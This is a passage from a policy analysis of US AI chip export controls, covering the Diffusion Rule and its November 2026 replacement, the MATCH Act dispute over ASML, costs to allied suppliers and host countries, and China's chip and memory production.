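The rising limits gave companies a reason to accept the security conditions. In early 2025, a middle-group country's allocation was larger than the limit for one national validated end user. By 2027, a company with that status could have held more than six times the country's entire allocation. BIS said it wanted the low allocations to encourage companies to apply for the status.

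### The control on model weights

The Diffusion Rule was also the first US rule to control AI models directly. It required a licence to export the weights of any closed (proprietary) model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The requirement also covered models trained abroad on chips made with US technology. Officials would by default deny licences for buyers outside the top group. Top-group companies could store their weights in most countries if they met security conditions, and could let customers anywhere use the models over the internet.

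BIS justified this control as a means of denial. If a terrorist organisation obtained a model's weights, it might keep the model's full capabilities permanently, and it could copy the weights at almost no cost. BIS therefore thought that even one diversion could be extremely dangerous.

But BIS exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the best open one. It reasoned that nobody would steal a model when they could download a better one for free. It also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and knew of no open model that had taken 10²⁶ operations to train. The exemption made the control follow the frontier. As open models improved, the control would stop covering capabilities that BIS had considered dangerous enough to license.

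CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* also points out that the rule gave middle-group developers a reason to publish their model weights. A developer that trained an advanced model on American chips would need a US licence to export the weights, unless it published them. Publication would have put the model within reach of the groups BIS was worried about. CSIS also expected publication to benefit China, the most prolific contributor to open-source AI.

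### A generation behind

CSIS thinks the rule aims to keep the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier. The rule's text supports this most clearly for national validated end users. BIS set their limits at the cluster size it thought would be "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" what was needed for the most advanced models.

As with ITIF's waiting period, however, a one-year delay in compute delays models by less than a year. The limits in BIS's schedule grow eightfold in two years, or about 2.8-fold a year. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year and everyone shares the gains, the owner would be less than four months behind under the lead formula. The gap would be nearly six months if software efficiency only tripled each year. The schedule was also a forecast made in January 2025, so the gap would have widened if leading companies had expanded their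 clusters faster than BIS expected. BIS planned to set the limits for later years in annual reviews.

The country allocation had a different effect because it was fixed. CSIS calculates that an allocation worth 50,000 H100s would cover only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 13,000 GB300s, and concludes that the caps would become more restrictive as chips improved. But the smaller number of new chips has the same total TPP, so a country wouldn't lose computing power, though it would fall further behind the frontier as leading companies built larger clusters.

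For denial, the fixed allocation becomes looser over time. Training the hypothetical dangerous model takes 200,000 H200s at the start, about four times a country's allocation of 49,900. If software efficiency triples each year, that allocation would be enough after about 15 months. Even if BIS left the rule unchanged, the same cap would thus become stricter for preserving a lead and more lenient for denial.

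The exception for small orders was a more serious weakness for denial. A group that bought 1,700 H200s a year would own 3,400 after two years. If software efficiency improved tenfold a year, the dangerous model would by then take only 2,000. At $30,000 apiece, each year's chips would cost about $50 million, which most extremists couldn't afford but a small state could. Carnegie also points out that one company could claim the exception repeatedly through shell companies. Thirty of them could have bought more chips in a single year than the country's allocation for all three years.

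BIS seems to have accepted these risks knowingly. It explained that its earlier rules had aimed to keep even small numbers of chips from countries of concern, whereas the Diffusion Rule dealt with large quantities going everywhere else. BIS wanted middle-group countries to be able to develop "any AI models short of the frontier". The rule therefore covered nearly every country, as denial requires, but its limits for most of the world were designed to protect a lead.

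### Non-enforcement and the question of parent companies

BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime and promised a replacement "in the future". The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

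When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, exporters asked whether an older requirement had gone too. Since November 2023, they had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies with Chinese parent companies, even if the buyers were in other countries. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) traces the confusion to the Diffusion Rule, which had moved the older requirement into the same paragraph as the worldwide one.

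On 31 May 2026, BIS addressed the confusion it had created more than a year earlier. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters still need a licence if the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever the buyer itself is. The guidance lets "bona fide" data centre operators keep using and servicing chips they already had, but it doesn't define "bona fide".

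Earlier in May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had decided that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule, so it could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt expect the decision to have little practical effect, since the office can't force BIS to enforce anything.

The parent-company test is useful for both goals because it covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries without restricting everyone else in the same country. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needs a licence, while a Malaysian hospital may not. But the test depends on exporters finding out who owns their customers, and at the time of the guidance it didn't stop a Malaysian company from buying chips and renting them to a Chinese one. CSIS gives a sense of the scale of such renting, citing projections that Malaysia would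 have about 3.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2027 and that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts of it, or about 18%.

### The November 2026 rule

In November 2026, BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS also restored the earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS uses D:1 for countries that raise national security concerns and D:4 for those that raise concerns about missile technology.

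BIS added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Exporters don't need a licence for those countries if the buyer or user has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States, but they must report the sale. The reports are monthly and the first were due on 1 December, according to the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). Gayed sees the exemption as a clear advantage for American cloud companies over foreign competitors.

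BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule. One is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, which lets BIS add a country to the list without first extending its legal reach. The other is an exception for private companies outside the arms-embargoed countries if they develop, make or store advanced chips, so that the controls don't interrupt production.

The rules are still a tier system in one sense, because they divide the world into three groups. China and the other arms-embargoed countries face the strictest treatment, a middle group needs licences, and everyone else can generally buy freely. But the Diffusion Rule restricted countries by default unless BIS had named them as trusted, whereas the November rule restricts only the countries BIS has named as risks.

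| | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Country that BIS hasn't singled out | Middle group, with a cap | Generally no licence |
| How a country enters the middle group | BIS doesn't name it as trusted or embargoed | BIS names it, or it is already in D:1 or D:4 |
| National allocation | 790 million TPP | None |
| Companies with easier access | Validated companies, within set limits | American companies in the five added countries, with reporting |
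| Closed model weights | Licence above 10²⁶ operations | No equivalent control |

Under the Diffusion Rule, Poland had the same allocation as Yemen, whereas under the November rule its companies can generally buy chips without a licence. The change was less welcome in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. CSIS notes that buyers there needed a licence for any advanced chip before 2025, and that the Diffusion Rule would have let them buy small quantities without one. The November rule restores the licence requirement.

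Like universal validated status, the exclusion for American companies lets BIS trust the owner of a data centre even where it doesn't trust the country. The exclusion is narrower, because a Japanese cloud company that could have applied for validated status now needs a licence to build in Malaysia, just as a Malaysian company does. It is also looser, because an American company no longer has to keep half its computing power in the United States. The November rule therefore drops the Diffusion Rule's most direct method of keeping compute in trusted places.

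Republican congressman John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said it would help to keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and protect America's lead in AI. The second claim is stronger, because the country provisions and the new limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies both target routes to China. A dangerous group based in an unlisted country can still buy chips without a licence as long as the exporter doesn't know of a forbidden user or use.

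### Carnegie's options for a replacement

Shortly before the administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, Carnegie set out four options. The government could revise the rule's tiers, license chips to the whole world in pursuit of an American monopoly, repeal the rule without replacing it, or negotiate a separate deal with each country.

Of these, a monopoly comes closest to what denial requires, because it would apply a low threshold to every country, including allies. Carnegie argues that it would defeat its own purpose, because American companies would lose access to allied electricity and customers, and Japan and the Netherlands might stop cooperating on controls over chipmaking equipment. This objection is persuasive if the goal is to preserve a lead. It also counts against denial, because a country that loses access to American chips has more reason to help China make its own, and a Chinese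 supplier might not check who its buyers are.

For 18 months, the policy was close to repeal without replacement. Carnegie called repeal without replacement a reasonable short-term response but predicted "whack-a-mole", with smugglers moving to a new country whenever BIS restricted one. At the time, the administration seemed likely to add controls on Malaysia and Thailand, and Carnegie thought smuggling might then shift to India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. In November 2026, BIS restricted Malaysia and Thailand together with Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. The longer list fits the prediction but doesn't prove that smugglers had moved, since BIS may simply have looked more widely for risks.

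If smugglers do move to other countries, a list of risky countries will always be somewhat out of date. That is tolerable if the goal is to preserve a lead, because each move takes smugglers time and money, but not if the goal is to deny a capability altogether.

Separate deals would let the United States ask each government for the concession that matters most in its case, such as an end to investment in Chinese chipmakers. Carnegie's main objection is that officials don't have time to negotiate dozens of them. The Biden administration took months to help broker one agreement between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. By comparison, BIS estimated that the Diffusion Rule would add about 800 submissions to its paperwork.

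Carnegie preferred to revise the tiers. Its proposal would have admitted the whole European Union, Israel, Switzerland and Iceland to the top tier, told governments in the middle tier that they could earn promotion, and given India a larger allocation. It would also have abolished the 7% limit on a trusted company's chips in any one country, which Carnegie thought added little security beyond the 25% limit. These changes would make it easier to supply friendly countries without sending many more chips to China, so they are well suited to preserving a frontier lead.

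Carnegie's proposal for small orders is less convincing. It would have cut the exception from about 1,700 H100s a year to 300, then doubled the limit each year for three years to allow for better chips. The limit would reach 2,400 in the fourth year, above the 1,700 Carnegie considered too generous, although a buyer would still get fewer chips over the four years (4,500 instead of 6,800). A rising limit makes sense if the aim is to keep ordinary buyers a steady distance behind the frontier, but denying a fixed capability would require lowering the limit as software improves.

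### Two countries that are hard to place

A tier system has to give each country a single grade, but at least two separate things matter: whether chips leak out of the country, and whose side its government and companies are on. This causes problems for at least two kinds of country.

The first case is a trusted ally with weak customs checks. CSIS infers that the Diffusion Rule unofficially screened for this, because Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania strongly support American security policy but weren't placed in the top group. On this reading, Washington doubted their ability to enforce export controls or saw them as diversion risks. Carnegie instead rates Poland and much of eastern Europe as low smuggling risks. Neither gives figures on how many chips these countries lose to smuggling, so the dispute is hard to settle.

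Suppose such an ally imports 100,000 H200s a year and 5% of them disappear. If all 5,000 reach China, where developers already own the equivalent of a million, they increase the Chinese total by 0.5%, and an American lead of ten to one falls to about 9.95 to one. If the goal is to preserve the lead, the ally should be in the top group, because the compute it adds to the American side far outweighs the leak. If the goal is denial, the ally's good intentions matter little, because 5,000 missing chips are six times what a group would need for a model that takes 820.

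A cap on the country's imports would reduce legitimate use by the same proportion as the leak. Security conditions on individual data centres are better targeted, and the Diffusion Rule imposed them on validated companies. The November rule provides no country-level measure for this ally until BIS discovers a problem and puts the country on the list, and by then several years' worth of chips could be missing.

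Few chips would be smuggled out of a non-aligned state with strong customs checks. Switzerland is a possible example, since CSIS attributes its place in the middle group to its long tradition of neutrality. Such a state is a safer customer than the ally if the danger is a small group buying on the black market, but denying the capability would still require some limit if the state itself might want it.

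The main risk to the frontier lead is that a neutral government may let its companies legally rent chips to the rival, which customs checks would not catch. If the country imports 100,000 H200s and local companies rent 30% of them to Chinese developers, China gains the use of 30,000 chips, six times the ally's leak, without any of them crossing the border. The November rule's limit on remote access addresses this risk, whereas moving the country down a tier would also penalise its hospitals and universities.

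| | Ally with weak customs checks | Non-aligned state with strong customs checks |
|---|---|---|
| Main risk | Smuggling | Legal rental to the rival, or use by the state itself |
| Treatment that suits the lead goal | Easy supply | Supply with limits on rental to the rival |
| Treatment that suits the denial goal | Checks on each data centre and small orders | Limits on the state's total, with fewer checks for smuggling |
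| AI Diffusion Rule | Could miss the top group because of diversion | Could miss the top group because of alignment |
| November 2026 rule | Free supply unless BIS lists it | Free supply unless BIS lists it, with limits on rental to Chinese companies |

The Diffusion Rule could have put both countries in the middle group with the same allocation, although they need almost opposite safeguards. A designer could avoid this by grading countries separately on leakage and alignment. The leakage grade would determine how closely officials inspect shipments and data centres, and the alignment grade would determine how much compute a country may hold and who its companies may rent it to. The ally could then earn lighter inspections by improving its customs service, and the neutral state could earn a larger allocation by limiting how much compute its companies rent to the rival.

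## Counting the commercial cost to allies and partners

Export controls also cost companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment, many of them in allied countries. How much they lose depends on the goal of the controls. A government that wants to preserve a lead has to restrict only the few products the frontier depends on, and in 2026 most of those have eager buyers elsewhere. Denying a fixed capability means also restricting older chips and equipment, and persuading every country that makes them to do the same.

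| Who pays | What they give up for the lead goal | What they also give up for the denial goal |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment makers, such as ASML and Tokyo Electron | Sales to the rival of the machines that make AI chips | Sales of older machines, to many more buyers |
| Memory makers, such as Samsung and SK Hynix | Sales of HBM to the rival | Sales of the ordinary memory in gaming cards |
| Foundries, such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company | AI chip orders from the rival's companies | Orders for weaker chips that buyers could combine |
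| US chip designers, such as Nvidia and AMD | Sales of their best chips to the rival | Sales of older chips to nearly everyone |
| Countries that host data centres | Rent from the rival's companies | Any tenant they can't vouch for |

### Who loses sales

ASML sells two main types of lithography machine, which print circuits on silicon with light. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest circuits, and its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a longer wavelength. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, so ASML's Chinese revenue comes from selling and servicing DUV machines.

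China provided 29% of ASML's revenue in 2023, 36% in 2024 and 33% in 2025, according to the Chinese business news outlet Caixin (2026). ASML expects that share to fall to about 20% in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

The share rose in 2024 even though Washington had tightened its rules in October 2023. The increase came partly from ASML working through a backlog of Chinese orders. Buyers who expect a ban also have good reason to order early, so the threat of a control can raise a supplier's sales before the control reduces them.

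Caixin's *ASML's China Sales Slump as Export Curbs Bite* (2026) treats the later fall in China's share of ASML's sales, to 19% in the first quarter of 2026, as a sign of the controls' growing effect. Most of the fall seems to come from growth in ASML's total sales. According to ASML's annual report for 2025, sales grew by €4.4 billion that year, or 15.6%, which implies a total of about €32.6 billion. A one-third share for China would be about €10.8 billion. For 2026 the company forecasts total sales of €44–45 billion, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高* (2026), and a 20% share for China would be €8.9 billion at the midpoint.

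Sales to China would therefore fall by about a sixth, while their share of the total falls by two-fifths. If sales to China had stayed level, their share would still have dropped to 24%, because sales elsewhere grew so fast. These figures are approximate, since ASML gives some regional shares for machines alone and others for all sales.

Japan's Tokyo Electron, which makes machines for coating and etching silicon, depended on China even more than ASML did. It reported over 40% of its sales from China in the year to March 2025, so a broad rule would hurt it more in proportion to its size.

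The South Korean memory makers lost Chinese customers for HBM when BIS restricted its export in December 2024. That costs them little for now, because both companies had already sold their entire 2026 supply of HBM. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company is in a similar position. It earned 11% of its 2024 revenue from Chinese customers, but American chip designers have since competed for its factory time.

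The US designers' best-documented losses are from 2025. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion when the government began requiring licences for the H20, and eventually wrote off $4.5 billion. AMD expected to lose up to $800 million on its own chip for China. These losses were largely on goods the companies had already made or ordered. Nvidia could have made fewer H20s with a year's notice, so the losses reflect how suddenly the rule took effect as well as how much it covered.

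### What ASML would lose under a narrow and a broad rule

The current dispute over ASML shows how quickly the cost rises as a rule broadens. Members of Congress have proposed the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would tighten limits on DUV machines and end the servicing of those already in China. According to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, people usually cite $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue at risk, but ASML could lose up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales.

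At the exchange rate Caixin used in April, the service revenue is €0.9 billion to €1.3 billion. The table compares this with ASML's expected 2026 sales, assumed to be €44.5 billion.

| Rule | Yearly sales lost | Share of 2026 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on EUV machines, as now | No existing sales | 0% |
| Ban on servicing machines in China as well | €0.9–1.3 billion | 2–3% |
| MATCH Act, as JPMorgan estimates it | About €4.5 billion | 10% |
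| Ban on all sales and servicing in China | €8.9 billion | 20% |

The broadest rule would cost ASML seven to ten times as much as the servicing ban. The zero in the first row is slightly misleading, because Chinese companies would presumably buy EUV machines if they could. But ASML has never had that revenue, so it doesn't have to cut anything.

The third row comes from the investment bank JPMorgan. *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%* (Pascoe, 2026) reports that the bank also expects earnings per share to fall by about 12%. In the bank's worst case, ASML loses up to half of its revenue from servicing immersion machines (the most advanced DUV type) in China, and Chinese demand for less advanced equipment falls by about a third. Pascoe also puts China at around half of ASML's current revenue, far above the company's own figure of 20%.

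All these figures leave out ASML's potential sales to other buyers. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company's customers keep raising their forecasts of how many machines they will need. ASML's net profit rose to €5 billion in the third quarter, from €2.1 billion a year earlier. Newsquawk's *ASML (ASML NA) CFO says low end of 2026 sales forecast range* reports that the recent growth in demand for DUV machines has come from outside China, and that other regions could make up for part of any lost Chinese sales.

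If ASML found other buyers for half of the sales JPMorgan expects it to lose, the loss would fall to about 5% of its sales. Immersion machines would be the easiest to sell elsewhere because chipmakers outside China want them. Older models would be harder to sell. They are used for mainstream chipmaking, and ASML's annual report says demand for that outside China was weak in 2025. A broad rule that also covers older models is therefore likely to cost the company more per euro of lost sales than a narrow one.

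### Losses beyond the banned trade

The best-known economic study of these costs looks at American suppliers. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff study, examined what happened to them after the US government put export controls on their Chinese customers. The suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese companies, including ones the controls didn't cover. The study found no evidence that they offset this by moving trade back to the United States or to friendly countries.

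Investors expected the damage to last. The suppliers' shares underperformed the market, losing about $130 billion in value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

The $130 billion reflects investors' guesses about all future profits, not a yearly loss, and the study covers controls on many goods besides AI chips. The study also predates the boom of 2026, in which suppliers have found it much easier to replace a customer. The finding about customers outside the controls is probably more useful to someone designing controls, because it means a narrow rule can cost more than the trade it bans.

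Suppose a servicing ban cost ASML €1.3 billion, and the company also gave up a quarter of its remaining Chinese business out of caution. That would add €1.9 billion, raising the total loss from 3% of sales to 7%. Clear rules reduce the loss from caution, because a company can check a published threshold to see which sales are still legal.

### How Washington brings allies in

Allied governments can restrict exports under their own laws. European Union law lets a member state require export licenses for goods that aren't on the common EU list for reasons of public security, and the Netherlands used this power in 2023 to control exports of its more advanced DUV machines. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its own control list that year.

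National lists work well for a small number of expensive machines from known factories. The number of governments that have to agree also depends on how broad the controls are. A ban on EUV machines needs only the Netherlands to agree, because ASML is the only company that makes them. A ban on immersion DUV machines also needs Japan, because Nikon makes some. Older equipment comes from many companies in several countries, including China, so a single holdout can defeat a regime that relies on restricting it.

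When persuasion fails, the United States can use the foreign direct product rule, although it has usually exempted close allies. In December 2024, BIS extended the rule to chipmaking equipment for certain Chinese factories but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which already had their own controls.

Washington has more direct leverage over the South Korean memory makers because they own large factories in China that need American equipment. Until the end of 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix had standing permission to import it. BIS replaced that permission with one-year licences. A chip factory takes many years to pay for itself, so a company that can't count on next year's licence has to treat the whole investment as uncertain, even if BIS never refuses an application.

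These Chinese factories make ordinary memory, while the two companies make their HBM in South Korea. A government concerned only with preserving its lead can therefore let the factories keep running. Ordinary memory also matters for denying fixed capabilities, because a small group could run a published model on gaming cards.

### The MATCH Act and the Dutch reply

The MATCH Act would replace much of this bargaining with a deadline. Its sponsors, including Republicans John Moolenaar and Pete Ricketts and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer, introduced it in both houses of Congress on 2 April 2026. According to IO+, it would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match US restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they didn't, BIS could extend US jurisdiction to foreign machines that contain US technology.

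Supporters of the bill argue that DUV machines make China's own AI chips possible. Chinese engineers expose each wafer several times to print finer circuits than the machines were designed for, although this raises both the cost and the share of chips that fail. Huawei's Ascend chips are made this way. IO+ reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 and probably have over 300 running. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that backs the bill, considers DUV lithography easier to control than any other bottleneck in the Chinese AI industry's supply chain.

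This argument is mainly about preserving the lead. Fewer working machines would mean fewer Ascend chips and a higher ratio of American to Chinese compute. The effect on denying capabilities would be much weaker, because nobody can recall the chips that machines in China have already produced, and factories elsewhere can make chips good enough to run a published model.

Critics cited by IO+ doubt that ending maintenance would stop Chinese progress, because engineers could take the machines apart, modify them and copy them. They also expect Beijing to retaliate, for example by further restricting exports of critical raw materials. Under decrees issued in 2026, China can heavily penalise a foreign company that breaks a contract to obey another country's sanctions, so ASML could be punished there for complying with a maintenance ban.

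The Dutch government has rejected the bill outright, calling its reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told the Dutch parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all, which would raise the loss from JPMorgan's estimate of 10% of sales to 20%. Much of the difference depends on how strictly BIS would apply the law.

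On 2 December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise" while beside the French president in Paris, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had voiced serious concerns two days earlier, according to the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Dutch members of parliament warned Congress that the United States could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect.

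The Dutch critics also complain of unequal treatment because Washington let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The complaint has some force because, by CNAS's estimates, the January 2026 rule would have let China import more than twice as much computing power as its own factories, which rely partly on Dutch machines, would produce that year.

The United States can reasonably argue that selling chips helps China less than selling lithography machines, because a chip adds to China's compute once, whereas a machine helps make new chips for years. Nvidia has also stopped selling the licensed H200s. But it is hard to ask an ally to give up sales to protect a lead that Washington seems willing to trade for revenue. The request would be easier to defend if the United States had stated how large a lead it wants.

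Moolenaar argues that ASML will lose its Chinese business with or without a ban. He told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing will use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. If he is right, a ban would cost ASML only the sales it would have made before then. Five years of Chinese sales at the 2026 level would total about €45 billion, which is a large loss for one company but much less than permanently losing a fifth of its revenue.

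### Countries that want data centres

Host countries lose investment rather than exports. The AI Diffusion Rule put 17 of the EU's 27 members in its capped middle group. On 13 January 2025, the day BIS announced the rule, Šefčovič and Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said in a joint statement that they were concerned about the limits on some member states. They argued that selling chips to Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

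Their argument is sound for the goal of preserving a frontier lead, since few of those chips would have reached China. It is weaker for the goal of denying fixed capabilities, because a small group can buy or rent chips in the EU just as it can elsewhere.

The November 2026 rule spared the EU but added licence requirements for five countries, four of them in South-East Asia. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026), the rule is likely to hurt Chinese companies that train models in South-East Asian data centres. But those companies are also the data centres' customers, and Garekar writes that the crackdown could "snuff out" the region's data centre boom (*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026).

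For Malaysia, that seems too strong. CSIS cited projections that ByteDance would lease about 18% of the country's data centre capacity by 2027. If the rule ended that business, 82% would remain, less whatever other Chinese companies rent. American companies can still build there without a licence. The greater risk for local firms may be that American competitors take over the growth, while Malaysia keeps the construction jobs and the electricity sales.

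Singapore has avoided a public quarrel. Two of its ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the rule, AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports. Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026) reports that a government spokesperson called Singapore "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links with the country to evade other countries' laws.

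This restraint may bring benefits. On 1 December, two weeks after the announcement, US under secretary of state Jacob Helberg praised Singapore's cooperation on export rules. AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) reports that he thinks Singapore can help set a standard for trusted data centres. If BIS accepted such a standard in place of individual licences, Singapore could recover much of what the rule costs it, and the United States would gain a partner to check who rents the chips.

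Malaysia had already tried to show that it could police the trade itself by requiring companies, from July 2025, to give 30 days' notice before exporting or transhipping advanced American AI chips. BIS still added Malaysia to the list. The November rule mainly targeted Chinese companies that rent chips inside Malaysia, and the notice requirement doesn't cover those rentals.

A denial regime would cost these countries far more. A dangerous group need not be Chinese, so the regime would have to check every tenant. In Malaysia, the checks would apply to all projected capacity instead of just the fraction that Chinese companies rent.

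### Whether buyers can go elsewhere

Companies that oppose broad controls often warn that customers will switch to other suppliers, so the seller will lose revenue and the government will gain nothing. Whether this is true depends on the product.

Buyers at the frontier have few alternatives. ASML has no competitor in EUV, and its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, doesn't regard Chinese lithography companies as a threat. Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) quotes him as saying that they have made no significant progress and lack motivation. But at the same results announcement, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to Zhang.

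The two statements are compatible. Chinese chipmakers have little reason to buy an inferior local machine while they can still get one from ASML, and a ban would give them that reason. ASML has an interest in both claims, since one reassures its shareholders and the other discourages Congress from imposing a ban. Even a well-funded competitor would need years to catch up, so in the short term a Chinese factory that lost access to ASML and Nikon would have to rely on the machines it already has.

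Data centre operators are in much the same position. A Malaysian company that can't get a licence for Nvidia's chips can't avoid the rule by buying from AMD, because the same controls apply. Huawei is the obvious alternative, but its output is limited and Chinese developers want its chips too, so it would have to turn away domestic customers to supply many foreign ones.

The warning is much more convincing for older products. Chinese companies such as Naura and AMEC already sell machines for etching and coating silicon, and several countries make the less demanding types of chip, so a buyer refused by an American or Japanese company can often find a substitute. Controls designed to preserve a lead can mostly leave this trade alone. Controls designed to deny fixed capabilities would have to restrict it, which would mean asking allies to give up the sales that competitors could most easily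 take over.

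## Allowing for the growth of rival chip industries

Export controls also shield the rival's chipmakers from foreign competition. China's chipmakers grew quickly in 2026, and by most counts they supplied about half or more of their home market. They still produced far less computing power than American companies could buy, mainly because they were short of high-bandwidth memory. The United States can keep a lead despite that kind of growth, but it can't deny China a fixed capability for long, because chips made in China don't need an American licence.

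### How a control helps local chipmakers

When an export control cuts off a foreign supplier, buyers turn to local chips, even if these are worse or cost more. Local chipmakers can then raise prices and sell everything they produce, and they spend the extra revenue on new designs and factories. But their output rises only as fast as they can get manufacturing equipment, improve their yield (the share of chips that work) and find memory to package with the processors.

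The Chinese memory maker CXMT is an example of the early steps. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites an October Reuters report that the company planned to start limited production of HBM3E although only 20% to 30% of its chips met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In testing, one version performed more like HBM3, the previous generation, and it will probably cost more than foreign equivalents. A customer free to order from SK Hynix would have little reason to buy it. But the United States tightened controls on HBM in December 2024, and Chinese firms have since bought HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times as much. Several Chinese chip designers have taken CXMT's samples.

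The table shows how this could affect a hypothetical rival that imports 800,000 H200-equivalents a year and makes 200,000 itself. Local output grows by half each year if imports continue at that level, but doubles each year if a ban stops them, because demand for local chips is then guaranteed.

| Year | Added that year, with imports | Added that year, under a ban | Total so far, with imports | Total so far, under a ban |
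|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 1,100,000 | 400,000 | 2,100,000 | 600,000 |
| 3 | 1,250,000 | 800,000 | 3,350,000 | 1,400,000 |
| 4 | 1,475,000 | 1,600,000 | 4,825,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 5 | 1,813,000 | 3,200,000 | 6,638,000 | 6,200,000 |
| 6 | 2,319,000 | 6,400,000 | 8,956,000 | 12,600,000 |

In the first year, the ban cuts the rival's new computing power by 80%, while the local makers' market share rises from 20% to 100%. By the sixth year, the rival has more compute than it would have had with imports. If the ban raised local growth to only 60% a year, that would take until the ninth year, and growing imports would delay it further. For a government trying to preserve a lead, the ban therefore helps for several years but may do harm later, and how soon depends on how much extra growth it causes.

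### The shortage of memory

In late 2026, memory was the tightest limit on China's AI chip output. Sources told Reuters that Chinese AI chipmakers couldn't get enough advanced memory to produce more. As memory costs rose, Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% in September. Cambricon's sales missed expectations as the supply of chips tightened.

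HBM is hard to make because one bad layer can ruin a stack. Suppose a stack has eight layers and each has the same independent chance of working. If that chance is 84%, 25% of stacks work, and if it is just under 96%, 70% do. CXMT could therefore be closer to SK Hynix in layer quality than in stack yield, and a modest improvement in its process could raise its output a lot.

Memory yield has a large effect on how many AI chips can be made. If a memory maker starts a million stacks a year and each chip needs six, as the H200 does, a 25% yield is enough for about 42,000 chips and a 70% yield is enough for about 117,000.

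Reports differ on CXMT's progress. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes the company as already making HBM3E in small quantities, whereas Reuters' sources expected limited production to begin by the end of December. The difference may only be in whether small quantities count as samples or production. Neither report describes large-scale production, and Downing (2026) writes in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume by late November.

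Downing also reports that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming the source, so it is unclear who makes it. The company plans to disclose a design with twice as many data pins (the connections that carry data) per unit area as the memory that Samsung and SK Hynix mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). The extra pins could let a stack move more data, but a design doesn't show that anyone can manufacture it at a reasonable yield.

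Lithography is the other main limit, because Huawei's suppliers have to print its chips with older machines. CNAS cites a Reuters report that China has apparently built a prototype EUV machine. But Chinese factories will still depend on the older machines until someone can build reliable EUV machines in quantity.

### How much computing power China makes

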